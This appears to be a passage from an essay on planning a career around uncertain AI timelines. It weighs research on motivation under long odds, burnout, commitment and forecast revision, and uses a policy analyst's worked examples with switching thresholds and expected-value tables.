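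A small chance can be worth acting on without justifying every sacrifice. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees that wearing a seatbelt isn't fanatical, but denies that this makes it reasonable to accept any sacrifice, however large, for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. It also matters how well the planner knows the probability. People can estimate a voter's influence from past elections, but the analyst's one in 100,000 is speculative, and she should shrink it like any other speculative estimate. By titotal's rule of thumb, an estimate that is ten times as uncertain gets about a hundredth of the weight. If a claimed payoff grows tenfold and becomes ten times as uncertain, it counts for about a tenth as much as before. This deals with many muggers, but only if enormous true payoffs are as rare as the bell curve in his model implies.

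## Keeping up effort on a plan that will probably not be needed

The scores in the policy analyst's table are based on her working equally hard on every plan, but she may not. If a plan helps only when AI arrives early, and she thinks AI will probably arrive late, she may struggle to care about the plan after a year or two. What a plan achieves depends on the effort she gives it, so her motivation belongs in the calculation along with probability and leverage.

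Suppose she is choosing between two plans, each useful only in its own scenario. Plan A would achieve 10 units in a scenario with a 20% chance, and plan B would achieve 3 units in a scenario with a 60% chance.

- Plan A: 0.2 × 10 = 2.0
- Plan B: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8

If impact is proportional to effort, A falls behind once she gives it less than 90% of the effort she would give B (1.8 ÷ 2.0). Losing four hours of a 40-hour week would eliminate its lead. A plan with a bigger lead can lose more effort and still be the better choice. In the analyst's first calculation, early work was worth 3.0 units and late work 2.1, so early work would stay ahead as long as it got more than 70% of the effort that late work would get.

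The 90% also depends on how impact responds to effort. If returns diminish, so that impact grows with the square root of effort, A needs only 81% of B's effort. If small differences in performance matter a lot, as they might in a contest for a senior post, impact could grow with the square of effort, and A would need 95%.

She should make this adjustment only once. If she based A's 10 units on what she achieved in an earlier job that she also half believed in, the figure already reflects the reduced effort.

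### What theories of motivation predict

According to expectancy-value theories, people's motivation depends on how likely they think their effort is to produce a result and how much they value that result. In the simplest version, motivation is the product of the two, as in an expected value calculation. The analyst would then be slightly more motivated by plan A than by plan B, because plan A's larger impact more than makes up for its lower probability.

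The psychologist John Atkinson reached a different answer by assuming that people take more pride in harder achievements. Atkinson (1957), in *Motivational Determinants of Risk-Taking Behavior*, set the value of succeeding at a task equal to 1 − P, where P is the chance of success as the person sees it. Motivation is then:

strength of the motive to achieve × P × (1 − P)

If the motive has a strength of 1, motivation peaks at 0.25 at a probability of 50%. It is 0.24 at 60%, 0.16 at 20% and 0.09 at 10% or 90%. An analyst whose effort followed this formula would give plan A two-thirds of the effort she gave plan B. Plan A would then be worth about 1.3 units, clearly less than plan B.

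Atkinson treated fear of failure in the same way. Failure is more humiliating on an easier task but also less likely, so a fearful person finds even odds the most threatening. Given a choice, such a person picks either a task that is almost certain to succeed or one so hard that nobody could blame them for failing. This gives the analyst reason to be suspicious if she finds a very unlikely scenario strangely comfortable to work on. But Atkinson expected fearful people who have to do a particular task to try hardest at even odds too, because they can avoid failure only by succeeding.

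He tested part of this by offering female college students a small cash prize for good performance on two 20-minute tasks. He varied the stated odds of winning by changing the number of competitors and prizes. The students did better at intermediate odds than at the extremes, whether they scored high or low on his measure of the motive to achieve.

The formula fits the analyst's problem less well than it first appears. Atkinson meant it for situations where people are motivated only by achievement, and he warned that other motives make behaviour much harder to predict. The analyst also wants to prevent a catastrophe, earn a salary and keep her colleagues' respect. And Atkinson's P is the chance of succeeding at a task, while the 20% in her calculation is the chance that anyone will need the work. If she thinks she has an even chance of writing workable emergency rules within two years, the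 task is at the peak of Atkinson's curve, however unlikely early AI is.

Research on goal-setting is more encouraging about difficult work. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who led much of it, argue that people perform better with specific, hard goals than with easy ones, provided they accept the goal and can reach it. Motivational intensity theory partly reconciles this with Atkinson. According to the theory, people spend no more energy than a task requires, so effort rises with difficulty until success looks impossible or not worth the trouble, and then drops. In one study, 98 students at Georgia State University chose how much effort to put into simulated projects and paid for it out of their earnings. They chose the most effort at the middle of three levels of difficulty.

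### When the reward depends on luck

Those theories mostly concern how hard a task is. The analyst needs to know how much effort people make when the task is manageable but the reward depends on chance. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, come closest to testing this. They recruited 9,861 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Each person worked under one of 18 sets of conditions, with about 550 people in each.

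One group earned a bonus of 1 cent for every 100 points. A second had a 1% chance of earning $1 for every 100 points, and a third had a 50% chance of earning 2 cents for every 100 points. All three bonuses had the same expected value, and working harder couldn't improve anyone's odds, just as the analyst can't make AI arrive early. The two groups whose bonuses depended on chance put in less effort than the group with the certain bonus.

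Gonzalez-Jimenez, an economist, ran a similar comparison in a laboratory and found the opposite for long odds. Participants worked harder for a 10% chance of a bonus than for certain pay that cost the employer the same. With chances of 30% and 50%, he found no difference. He suggests that some people give small probabilities too much weight, which makes a long shot unusually attractive. DellaVigna and Pope looked for this kind of overweighting and didn't find it. They also reviewed 42 earlier papers on incentives like theirs, but most of the comparisons appeared in only a few of them. Many experiments have tested how people weigh small probabilities, but their participants chose between lotteries instead of working. The effect of long odds on effort is therefore still unsettled, even for ten-minute tasks.

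Other results from the same experiment suggest that the loss may be small. Compared with people who earned no bonus, those who earned 1 cent per 100 points did 33% more, and those who earned a tenth of that did 24% more. Cutting the bonus by nine-tenths therefore reduced effort by only about 7%. If the analyst responded to a lower chance of success as these people did to lower pay, she might stay above the 90% that plan A needs.

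The results for charity are less reassuring. When the bonus went to the Red Cross, people worked about equally hard whether the charity received 1 cent or 10 cents per 100 points. They seemed to enjoy helping without paying attention to how much they helped. If the analyst is like them, plan A's 10 units won't motivate her much more than plan B's 3. The large impact that justifies plan A may therefore do little to keep her working on it despite its poor odds.

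### Thinking about what to do otherwise

A planner who expects to be wrong about the date will naturally think about what she would do next. Shin and Milkman (2016), in *How backup plans can harm goal pursuit*, found that thinking about a backup plan can reduce effort. In four experiments, they offered people a small reward for doing well at unscrambling sentences. Before starting, some participants had to think of another way to get something similar. For example, those working for a free snack thought about where else on campus they could find free food.

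| Reward | Participants | Sentences solved with a backup plan | Sentences solved without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free snack | 160 at a university | 4.21 | 4.48 | −6% |
| Skipping a five-minute task | 119 online | 6.67 | 7.23 | −8% |
| Skipping a five-minute task | 368 online | 6.80 | 7.14 | −5% |
| An extra $1 | 134 at a university | 2.38 | 3.32 | −28% |

Each of the two online experiments had an extra group to test other explanations. In one, people read about easy ways to save five minutes but made no plan. In the other, people listed what they would do with five spare minutes. Both groups did almost as well as people with no extra instructions, so neither a less attractive reward nor tiredness from brainstorming explains the result.

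Shin and Milkman think a backup plan makes failure less painful and so weakens the desire to succeed. In the last experiment, people with a backup plan said they had wanted the dollar less, and controlling for this shrank the difference in performance by about a third. But they answered after the task, so some who had done badly may have told themselves they had never much wanted the money.

This evidence only weakly supports any general rule. Several of the differences were barely statistically significant, and a search found no direct replication. Napolitano and Freund (2017) ran five related studies in *First evidence for the backup plan paradox*, but they used "backup plan" to mean a second way of reaching the same goal, such as a speaker's notes for a talk she hopes to give from memory, whereas Shin and Milkman meant a different goal to pursue after the first one fails.

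In the first of the five studies, 160 people earned 10 cents for each shape they named correctly by logic. They could also look at a crib sheet they had made, but then a correct answer earned only 7 cents. People who used the sheet remembered making it as harder work than people who didn't use it, though it hadn't taken them any longer. Napolitano and Freund had meant to compare an easy-to-make sheet with a laborious one, but so many people assigned to the laborious version gave up that the researchers had to leave that group out. Most of their evidence is therefore correlational. In the fourth study, an experiment with 204 people, having a backup plan did no harm by itself. People did worse when they thought the backup was very useful, apparently because they switched to it.

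The analyst's plans for late AI may do less damage than a backup plan for getting a snack. Shin and Milkman expect little harm when luck or something else outside a person's control decides the result, and she has no control over when AI arrives. Having a plan for late AI doesn't make it less painful if AI arrives early and the rules she wrote for it are bad. They also report a study in which people became more committed to a goal after thinking of a second way to reach it. If she thinks of her goal as preventing a catastrophe, rather than being ready for early AI, her late plan is another way to reach it.

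According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Research shows backup plans may keep you from achieving your goal*, Shin suggests as a compromise that people could do everything they can for their main goal before making a backup plan. This works only for people whose backup plan can wait.

A good backup can also add enough value to justify some loss of effort. The analyst's plan to do direct work now and train later if AI hasn't arrived had an expected value of 5.45 units, compared with 4.2 for direct work alone. Having the second step ready is therefore worthwhile unless it cuts her effort by more than about 23%. In three of the four experiments, the loss of effort was well below that.

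### From ten minutes to several years

The participants in these experiments worked for an hour at most, for strangers and for trivial rewards, and they knew the exact odds. The analyst would be working for years towards something she cares about a great deal, and nobody knows the odds that her work will be needed.

Long odds could have a larger effect over that time, because small daily doubts might lead her to start leaving early and then to look for another job. The effect could also be smaller, because after a few months she would have colleagues who relied on her, a manager who noticed missed deadlines, and skills she enjoyed using. She would probably think about her daily work much more often than about when transformative AI will arrive. The experimenters also assigned participants to conditions at random, whereas people choose their own careers, so those who take on long shots may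 be unusually good at tolerating them.

She therefore can't work out from these experiments whether to use 95%, 80% or 50% for her effort on plan A. They show only that a loss is plausible and could easily be big enough to matter when two plans are close. Her own past is probably a better guide. If she has worked on an unlikely project before, she can look up how many hours she put in and what she finished. If she hasn't, she could spend a month on each plan before committing, though her enthusiasm in the first month may not last.

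### Accounts from people who work on AI risk

People who have tried to keep working on a plan that would probably not be needed can describe experiences that a ten-minute task can't reproduce. But their accounts can't show how common those experiences are, and people who got discouraged and quit are less likely to have written one.

In his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt doubted that many people would spend twenty years of their lives on work that would probably look wasted in the end. He also thought hindsight would make the decision to do that work look worse than it was. If someone prepares for early AI because they give it a 1% chance, and it doesn't come, people will by then understand AI better. They will usually think the chance was far below 1%, perhaps zero, even if preparing was a sensible bet.

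He also saw a pull in the other direction, since people like problems that are close and concrete. He guessed that the fear of looking silly was stronger, so too little work would go into preparing for early AI. Ord now suspects that professionals bet too heavily on early AI, so the balance may have changed, possibly because so many respected people now expect early AI that preparing for it no longer looks silly. Neither he nor Ord measured either effect.

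This kind of disappointment may also be hard to bear because it reaches everyone at once. When ten researchers try ten unlikely experiments, one may succeed, and the others can feel that the whole effort was worthwhile. But if ten people prepare for early AI and it arrives late, they are all wrong and have no success to share.

In *Fighting without hope*, the blogger Akash separates three things that people often confuse. Epistemic hope is the belief that a plan is likely to work, emotional hope is feeling good about the plan, and effort is the time and energy a person gives it. He imagines two people who each think their plan has less than a 10% chance of working. Bob is proud of taking on a hard problem, while Carol feels frustrated and hopeless, but both work hard. Akash knows people like Bob and sometimes feels like Carol himself.

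A planner can use this distinction to decide which of the three to work on. The analyst can try to feel better about plan A, or find ways to work steadily whatever she feels, without persuading herself that early AI is more likely than she thinks. Carol is a less convincing model. Akash suggests she might keep going out of habit, dignity or having nothing better to do, and some of these reasons may not last through several bad years.

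Greenblatt expects planning for early AI to have a psychological advantage. He thinks people find it easier to think practically about a near date, and that this protects them from some biases. He gives no evidence, but DellaVigna and Pope found that people worked less when they had to wait two or four weeks for their bonus, which fits his view. Part of the advantage may come from familiarity rather than from the near date, since someone who studies today's AI systems can test her ideas right away, even if she is preparing for AI in 2040.

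A campaigner for a pause on AI development describes people who rely entirely on a near date to keep themselves going. She suspects that many people she knows repeat "three years" like a mantra and believe they only have to hold out until they succeed or die. Some become so exhausted that they start to see an advantage in dying. Urgency also leads them to prefer the hope of a viral video to the slow work of building up protests, although she thinks the video has a much lower expected value. When she explains that her own strategy will take three to six years, they accuse her of not taking the danger seriously.

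She has an interest in persuading people to be patient, because her organisation needs volunteers who stay. But the effort calculation leaves out her point that an anxious person can work more hours than anyone else and achieve little, because panic has made them choose the wrong tasks. A reader asked whether she meant that nobody should prepare for the earliest scenarios. She replied that people who claim to be doing so may only be panicking, and that if nothing can work within three years, they should spend their time on something slower. Her objection is therefore to frantic activity and doesn't apply to an experienced official with a practical two-year plan.

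### Exhaustion and pointlessness

The analyst can roughly estimate the effect of exhaustion. Suppose she could work at 130% of her normal pace for three years. If AI arrives then, she will have done the equivalent of 3.9 normal years of work instead of 3. If AI takes ten years, her total will depend on how exhausted she is after the first three.

| After three years at 130% | Total if AI arrives in year 3 | Total if AI arrives in year 10 | Chance of AI in year 3 needed to justify the sprint |
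|---|---|---|---|
| She takes a year off, then works normally | 3.9 | 9.9 | 10% |
| She leaves the field for good | 3.9 | 3.9 | 87% |
| (Steady work throughout) | 3.0 | 10.0 | |

If she would need only a year off afterwards, sprinting is a good bet even when early AI is unlikely. If she would burn out completely, she should sprint only when she is nearly certain of the date, though she could accept a lower probability if her early years counted for more than her later ones. Her decision depends at least as much on how well she recovers from overwork as on her forecast. People who have never worked at that pace for three years may not know how well they would recover, so they have good reason not to start by assuming they will be fine.

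People preparing for late AI can usually work at a normal pace, but they may wonder why they are bothering. For example, a student might start a six-year doctorate in January 2027 and, a few months later, read a forecast that AI may outperform human researchers before she graduates. Each new model may make her thesis look more pointless, and it will be years before she can show anyone that it was useful. If she slows down, it may be a long time before anyone notices.

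The two kinds of disappointment also come at different times. Someone preparing for early AI is least likely to doubt her work at the start, and learns that it wasn't needed when the expected date passes. The student has doubts from the first month, but they should fade as more time passes without AI arriving. If AI does arrive early, her choice of thesis will matter less than more urgent problems that affect everyone.

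The analyst should therefore apply the effort discount to both plans, because discounting only the less likely scenario would bias her against it. If she would give plan A 85% of her full effort and plan B 90%, her effort on A is 94% of her effort on B, and A stays ahead.

### What might help

One remedy is to set goals that don't depend on when AI arrives. The analyst can't control whether anyone will need emergency rules, but she can try to finish a draft by June and have three experienced regulators agree that it would work. That goal is specific and difficult, as Locke and Latham recommend, and Atkinson's theory predicts that she will try hardest if she has about an even chance of reaching it. But she may begin to choose goals because she can reach them, and polish a draft that would be no use in an emergency.

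Intermediate results help even more if they are valuable in themselves. Suppose she changes plan A so that it also produces 1 unit of value in the 80% of cases where its scenario doesn't occur, perhaps by training officials who will be useful later. Its expected value rises to 2.8 units, and it can beat plan B with as little as 64% of the effort. The change also makes it easier to stay motivated, because she no longer has to think the work will probably be wasted.

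Colleagues can also help. Akash recommends spending time with people whose determination and honesty you admire, and one reader compared the work to war, where most soldiers fight for the people beside them rather than for a cause. DellaVigna and Pope found some evidence that other people affect effort in a ten-minute task. Among participants who earned no bonus, those who learned that many others had scored over 2,000 points worked harder, and so did those who knew they would see how they compared with others. These two messages and a third, which asked people to try their best because the researchers were interested in the results, raised effort by 15–21%. But colleagues can also spread panic. The campaigner says that when someone stops living in a constant state of emergency, friends often try to pull them back because they mistake urgency for seriousness.

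*Maintaining motivation in difficult times* suggests that people write a letter to their future selves before they begin. In it, they should admit that the work will be hard, give the chance of failure as a percentage, explain that the attempt was still worth making, and name a date when the work will end. The author has done this twice and found it comforting to know that he had put himself in that position on purpose. He also suggests weighing the odds carefully at the start and then not reconsidering them until the work is done.

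A letter of this kind partly addresses Cotton-Barratt's worry about hindsight. If AI hasn't arrived by 2031, the analyst can read that she gave early AI a 20% chance and had good reasons to prepare for it, so she is less likely to think she was a fool. Neither the letter nor a single outcome can show that 20% was a reasonable estimate, and the letter won't stop other people from laughing unless she told them the odds in advance. The advice was for a hard stretch of weeks or months, and someone with a five-year plan can't ignore new evidence for all five years. The analyst could instead set a date to look at the forecasts again and try not to worry about them until then.

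The same essay recommends preparing a "line of retreat", which means imagining failure in detail and planning what to do if it happens. This seems to contradict Shin and Milkman, because a line of retreat is a kind of backup plan. The essay predicts that people will work better once they stop panicking, while the experiments suggest that they work less hard once failure stops frightening them. Both could be right about different people, since the participants in the experiments were working for a free snack and probably weren't panicking about failure. Someone who lies awake worrying about failure probably has more to gain from a line of retreat than someone who already finds it easy to put the work off.

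Akash's simpler suggestions include seeing friends and noticing which tasks and surroundings are motivating. He also suggests asking whether a loss of motivation is a sign that something is wrong with the plan. The analyst may be tired, or she may have noticed that the rules she is writing would never get through parliament. In the second case, she should lower her estimate of the plan's impact, because forcing herself to feel more enthusiastic would only hide the problem.

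All of this takes time she could have spent on the work itself. Suppose she would give plan A 85% of the effort she would give plan B, which makes plan A worth 1.7 units, less than plan B. If weekly meetings with supportive colleagues took up 3% of her working time and raised her effort to 95% for the rest, her total would be 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%. Plan A would then be worth 1.84 units, slightly more than plan B. If the meetings took up 6% of her time, plan A would be worth only 1.79 units, and she should choose plan B.

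## Committing to a plan and deciding when to revise it

A doctorate, a research group or a set of emergency rules takes years of steady work, and the policy analyst may have to turn down other jobs before it produces anything. The forecast behind her plan will probably change several times before she finishes. If she revises the plan every time, she will finish nothing, but if she never revises it, she may spend years preparing for a scenario that has become very unlikely.

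### How much forecasts move

In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that could replace an AI company's whole coding staff. Meanwhile, Metaculus users were pushing back their forecast for a different milestone, weakly general AI. A planner would have hurried or thought she had more time, depending on whose forecast she followed.

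Both forecasts have since moved earlier. In November, AI Futures Project said that a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than an automated coder, would likely arrive during 2027. The Metaculus median had already fallen by nearly a year between July and October.

| When users gave the forecast | Median for weakly general AI | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
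| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 11 months |

The October date is only five months later than the one from August 2025, but the time left has nearly halved, which matters more to someone deciding whether to start a two-year course.

Forecasts change more over longer periods. Ord reports that the average Metaculus forecast for AGI went from about 50 years away to about five within five years, and that AI researchers' forecasts became roughly 30% shorter between surveys in 2022 and 2023. But individuals don't all move in the same direction. When Ord wrote his essay, Kokotajlo's forecast for the automation of remote jobs was later than it had been in 2023, and Erdil's was earlier.

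The analyst can't safely extrapolate these trends. If she expects next year's evidence to make her forecast earlier, she already has a reason to make it earlier now. But she can predict how her forecast will change if time passes without AI arriving, and decide today what she would do then. She gives early, middle and late AI chances of 25%, 35% and 40%. If the early period ends without AI and she learns nothing else, the chance of the middle scenario rises to 47% (35 ÷ 75) and that of the late one to 53%.

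### Committing to a goal one expects to miss

Some philosophers doubt that a person can seriously commit to something while expecting to fail. In *Belief and Difficult Action*, Marušić (2012) describes a smoker who decides to quit despite having read that most ex-smokers try several times, often eight to ten, before they succeed. Believing that he will never smoke again would go against the evidence, but if he thinks he will probably fail, his decision hardly seems serious, and he has little reason to move his dinner reservation to the non-smoking section.

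Marušić argues that if the smoker has good reasons to quit, he should believe he will succeed, because quitting is up to him in the sense that he can fail only by ceasing to try. Getting into Yale Law School is not up to an applicant in this sense, since she may do her best and still lose to stronger candidates. Marušić and Schwenkler add in *Agency and Evidence* (2022) that it is a mistake either to treat one's own future actions like the result of a lottery or to ignore the evidence about them.

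The analyst's plan involves both kinds of uncertainty. Whether she keeps working on emergency rules for two years is largely up to her, but she has no control over when AI arrives. Even if Marušić is right that she may believe, against the evidence, that she will keep working, her beliefs about the date must still follow the evidence. She can commit to having the rules ready while expecting that nobody will need them, just as a town can keep a fire brigade without expecting a fire tonight.

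Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, object that hardly any long project is up to a person in Marušić's sense. A doctoral student with talent and full funding still can't know at the start whether continued effort will be enough. Looking only at one's reasons for succeeding is also dangerous in practice. If the analyst has abandoned three long projects before, she should consider that when deciding whether to have a colleague hold her to deadlines.

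### When setbacks should change a plan

Morton and Paul argue that people often give up on difficult goals because they lose confidence that more effort will work, not just because they give in to temptation. They suggest that commitment should raise the amount of evidence a person needs before she changes her mind about her chances. Refusing ever to reconsider would be a mistake, since quitting is often right and people need to know about their failures to improve.

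For example, a student choosing between subjects might reasonably rule out English after one disastrous grade. Once she has committed to physics, a single bad exam should no longer persuade her that she lacks the ability. She should still change how she studies and keep track of her bad results, and if they continue, her confidence should eventually fall sharply. Morton and Paul think this is rational because the evidence about a long project often leaves room for more than one reasonable conclusion. But an adult who has tried many times and never run a mile in under ten minutes would be deluded to think a world-class running career was plausible, however firmly she resolved to have one.

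Suppose the analyst starts with a 60% chance of producing usable rules, and each rejection of a draft is 1.5 times as likely if she will eventually fail as if she will succeed. An observer who updated after every rejection would lower her chance to 50%, then 40%, then 31%. If she reasoned as Morton and Paul recommend, she might stay at 60% after two rejections and drop to 31% after the third. If she planned to quit once her confidence fell below 45%, she would make one more attempt than if she updated like the observer.

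She could get the same extra attempt by updating every time and setting her quitting point at 35%. Morton and Paul would probably reply that a person who believes her chances are poor will struggle to see the point of continuing. That may be true of some people. But the analyst also shares her estimates with colleagues and ministers, so keeping them up to date and using a patient rule for quitting seems safer than letting her beliefs lag behind the evidence.

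*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects instead that Morton and Paul overlook the importance of freedom, and so have trouble explaining how a person's reasoning before she commits fits with her reasoning afterwards. A student who keeps revising a rejected paper and a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine may have the same odds of success, but only the student can do anything to improve the result. The analyst has no more control over when AI arrives than the gambler has over the slot machine. She may reasonably resist discouraging evidence about her own ability, but she has no such reason to resist new evidence about timelines.

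Morton and Paul also think the right amount of persistence depends on a person's circumstances. A poor student who stays in a course and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, so he may do better to react quickly to early signs of failure. An analyst with no savings has a similar reason to set stricter limits than a colleague who could afford two wasted years.

### When overconfidence helps

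Confidence can increase effort, so the analyst might be tempted to believe in early AI more strongly than the evidence warrants. *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, by Bénabou and Tirole, presents an economic model of this temptation. Confidence in their abilities motivates people with imperfect willpower, so they have a reason to protect it, partly through what they remember and forget. They have to weigh that benefit against the risks of overconfidence. Bénabou and Tirole's earlier working paper, *Self-Confidence*, uses the same theory to explain why people sometimes ignore important signals or choose overambitious tasks at which they are sure to fail.

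Suppose the analyst's plan would achieve 10 units of value in a scenario with a 20% chance, but her doubts cut her effort to 80%. The plan then has an expected value of 1.6 units. If she persuades herself that the scenario has a 50% chance and works at full effort, the plan's true expected value rises to 2.0. Someone then offers her a project worth 4 units if the scenario doesn't occur. Its expected value is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so she should accept. But she refuses, because her inflated forecast values her present plan at 5 units and the new project at only 2. Her optimism added 0.4 units by raising her effort, but it also led her to refuse a project worth 1.2 units more than her plan.

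Self-deception also has limits in the model. A rational person can't systematically fool herself, because if she knows she tends to forget bad news, she will trust her own optimism less. Bénabou and Tirole find that positive thinking can improve a person's welfare but can also defeat itself. Their theory is mainly about confidence in one's abilities, and the analyst can't use it to work out how much a false belief about AI's arrival would help her work.

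### How beliefs drift towards the plan

Someone who has moved to another city to prepare for early AI has a reason to find early forecasts convincing, and a student three years into a doctorate has the same kind of reason to prefer late ones. Either may become overconfident without meaning to, just by remembering the studies that support their choice better than the studies that don't.

Colleagues can strengthen the effect. People who expect early AI are more likely to apply for jobs preparing for it, so the staff in those jobs will tend to have unusually early forecasts even if none of them changes their mind. New hires may then mistake their colleagues' view for that of experts in general.

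They may also count the same evidence several times. Suppose the analyst gives early AI a 20% chance and nine colleagues each say 40%. If she averages all ten figures, she gets 38%. But if the nine took their figure from the same published forecast, she has only two independent opinions, which average 30%.

Greenblatt tries to avoid this problem, which he calls a deference cascade. When he gives probabilities, he usually stays close to what he would think without deferring to other people. Taking their views into account makes his distribution a little wider and its median later. He admits that he can't fully separate his own views from theirs, because he formed his by talking to many people.

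We can only guess how far beliefs drift among people who plan for AI, but keeping a written record is an easy precaution. The analyst should write down her forecast, the date and the exact milestone before she talks to colleagues or looks at her plan. She should record leverage and the planning weight in separate columns.

| Entry | Chance of early AI | Leverage if early | Leverage if late | Planning weight on early AI |
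|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30% | 10 | 3 | 59% |
| Next year, if a new law makes her early work more useful | 30% | 15 | 3 | 68% |
| Next year, if she comes to expect AI sooner | 40% | 10 | 3 | 69% |

The two possible entries for next year have almost the same planning weight, but for different reasons. In the first, she has learned nothing about when AI will arrive, but if she recorded only the last column, she might later remember the increase as evidence that AI was coming sooner. She can also write down a few predictions to check within a year. If AI repeatedly progresses more slowly than she predicted, her forecast may have shifted to match her plan for early AI.

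Morton and Paul object to keeping "two sets of books", in which a person has one attitude that follows the evidence and a more hopeful one that guides her actions. They compare this to climbing a ladder as if it were sound while believing that it isn't. The objection would apply to an analyst who thought early AI unlikely but acted as if it were probable, but not to one who records probability and impact in separate columns. She can consistently believe that AI will probably arrive late and that her work would matter most if it arrived early.

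Morton and Paul discuss a possible exception from the philosopher Jacob Ross, who argues that people have some reason to prefer theories on which their choices make a bigger difference, even if those theories are less probable. Morton and Paul reply that this could justify acting on an improbable theory only when success would be worth far more than any alternative. A planning weight already accounts for this condition.

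### The public cost of naming a year

People can easily mistake a scenario that planners present in public for a forecast. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. One reader commenting on Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum found it slightly dishonest to choose a year earlier than either median.

One of the scenario's authors replied that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that changing a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. They wanted to describe one person's view instead of a compromise, and the others found 2027 plausible enough. The author thought writers could use the most likely year if it fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and they were open about it, but added that pushing for a date between Kokotajlo's view and the others' would probably have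 been reasonable.

Other readers defended the choice. One compared the scenario to a project whose steps add up to four months, although an experienced manager would allow six for delays. A detailed story has to describe particular events, so it can't easily include delays that nobody can foresee. Another argued that people should hear about a serious danger that might come much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. The first reader still feared that the public would remember only the year, and would dismiss the authors as people who are always wrong if that year passed without the predicted events.

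Ord shares this worry. Many people have heard of the scenario, and he says many news outlets reported it as a firm prediction. He expects some of the damage to come in 2027, and it could affect people who never endorsed the date. But AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027, so the year no longer looks so early. If the group is right, the title may instead make its authors more credible. Neither outcome would show whether 2027 was a sensible choice in 2025.

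A range is safer, though harder to explain. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. One reader proposed giving the dates by which a forecaster sees a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of its arrival, but another thought three numbers would confuse more than 90% of people. If the analyst briefs a minister, she could use Ord's sentence and then explain that her emergency rules are for the early part of the range, so the minister has less reason to treat them as a prediction.

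### When to review and when to switch

Morton and Paul draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who thinks people should normally carry out their plans without reconsidering them unless the world turns out differently from what they expected. He also favours reconsidering from time to time when the stakes are high and people have an easy chance to think calmly. Fixed review dates, perhaps every six months, give the analyst that chance without making her rethink her career every time a company releases a model. She can also list a few events that would justify an early review, such as independent confirmation that AI does most of a leading company's research.

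She should decide before each review what result would make her switch. Without switching costs, direct work overtakes training when her chance of early AI passes 34%. Now suppose that changing plans costs 1 unit, because she would lose contacts and have to learn a new job. If she is already training, the extra value of direct work has to exceed that cost:

8e + 2.93 × (1 − e) − 1 > e + 6.47 × (1 − e)

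Here e is the chance of early AI, and the condition holds when e is above 43%. If she is already doing direct work, the cost counts against moving to training, so she should switch only when e falls below 24%. Between 24% and 43%, she should stay where she is.

Suppose her forecasts at four successive reviews are 30%, 38%, 31% and 37%. If she starts in training and switches every time the forecast crosses 34%, she will change plans three times and lose 3 units. If she includes the switching cost in her rule, she won't change at all. Morton and Paul mention the philosopher John Broome's example of Abraham, who keeps taking his son Isaac to and from the mountain where God has told Abraham to sacrifice him. Abraham displeases both God and Isaac, although either choice might have been defensible if he had kept to it.

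The time and money she has already spent shouldn't count as a reason to continue. But if she has finished half a course, she needs only half as much time to get the full benefit, so completing it may now be the better choice even if she wouldn't start it again. At each review, she should recalculate the scores as well as the probabilities.

### Work that improves the forecast

The analyst can also choose work that helps her decide. If she trusts Ord's and Greenblatt's forecasts equally, she gives early AI a 35% chance, and learning which forecast was right before she chose would be worth about 0.7 units. She couldn't learn this for certain from any real project, but suppose a few months of measuring how well AI does government work would point to the right forecast four times out of five.

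- If the results point to Greenblatt, her chance of early AI rises to 44%, and she chooses direct work.
- If they point to Ord, it falls to 26%, and she chooses training, which is then worth 0.8 units more.

Without the project, she would choose direct work, which is slightly ahead at 35%. The project helps only if it points to Ord, which it has an even chance of doing, so it is worth about 0.4 units (0.5 × 0.8). She should do it if she gives up less than that to do it. If she had already started direct work and switching meant losing 1 unit, the project would be worth nothing for this decision, because she wouldn't switch even if it pointed to Ord. Evidence about timelines is most valuable before she commits, or while she can still change course with little loss.

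### Shlegeris's four-year plan

In 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separated his planning date from his forecast. He decided to act as if he had four years before AI progress would require a substantial change in his work, followed by three years before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. He said the first period was shorter than his median estimate, while the second was about as long as he expected.

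He called the first period the midgame, when he could do exploratory research and develop methods for later use. In the second, the endgame, companies would see themselves as building models that would soon transform the world. He expected to work at one of those companies then, or at least work much more closely with them, because there might be no time left to develop fundamentally new techniques.

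He set his pace by comparing himself to a first-year student on a four-year degree, for whom each month is about 2% of the total. A month is then long enough to matter, but there is still time to learn. He had felt exhausted and rushed for much of the previous year, and guessed that this had made him less productive. He considered comparing himself to a second-year student, with three years left, but thought four years was a more reasonable assumption.

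Shlegeris planned to put about 70% of his effort into succeeding during the midgame and about 20% into learning things with no immediate benefit. He was studying AI systems that generate images and other data, partly to understand how progress in machine learning happens, which could improve both his research and his later judgments about timelines. He also planned to ask people at AI companies whether his ideas for the endgame made sense, which would take little effort and make a later move easier.

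Shlegeris's four years run out in 2027, but he tied the change of plan to an event as well as a date. The event is hard to recognise, because companies might spend years calling their next models transformative before they build one that is. In early 2025, Amodei was already saying that AI smarter than almost all humans would most likely arrive by the end of 2027. Anyone who copied Shlegeris's plan would need a clearer test, such as whether a company has handed most of its research to AI, and a date to check for it even if no company has announced anything.
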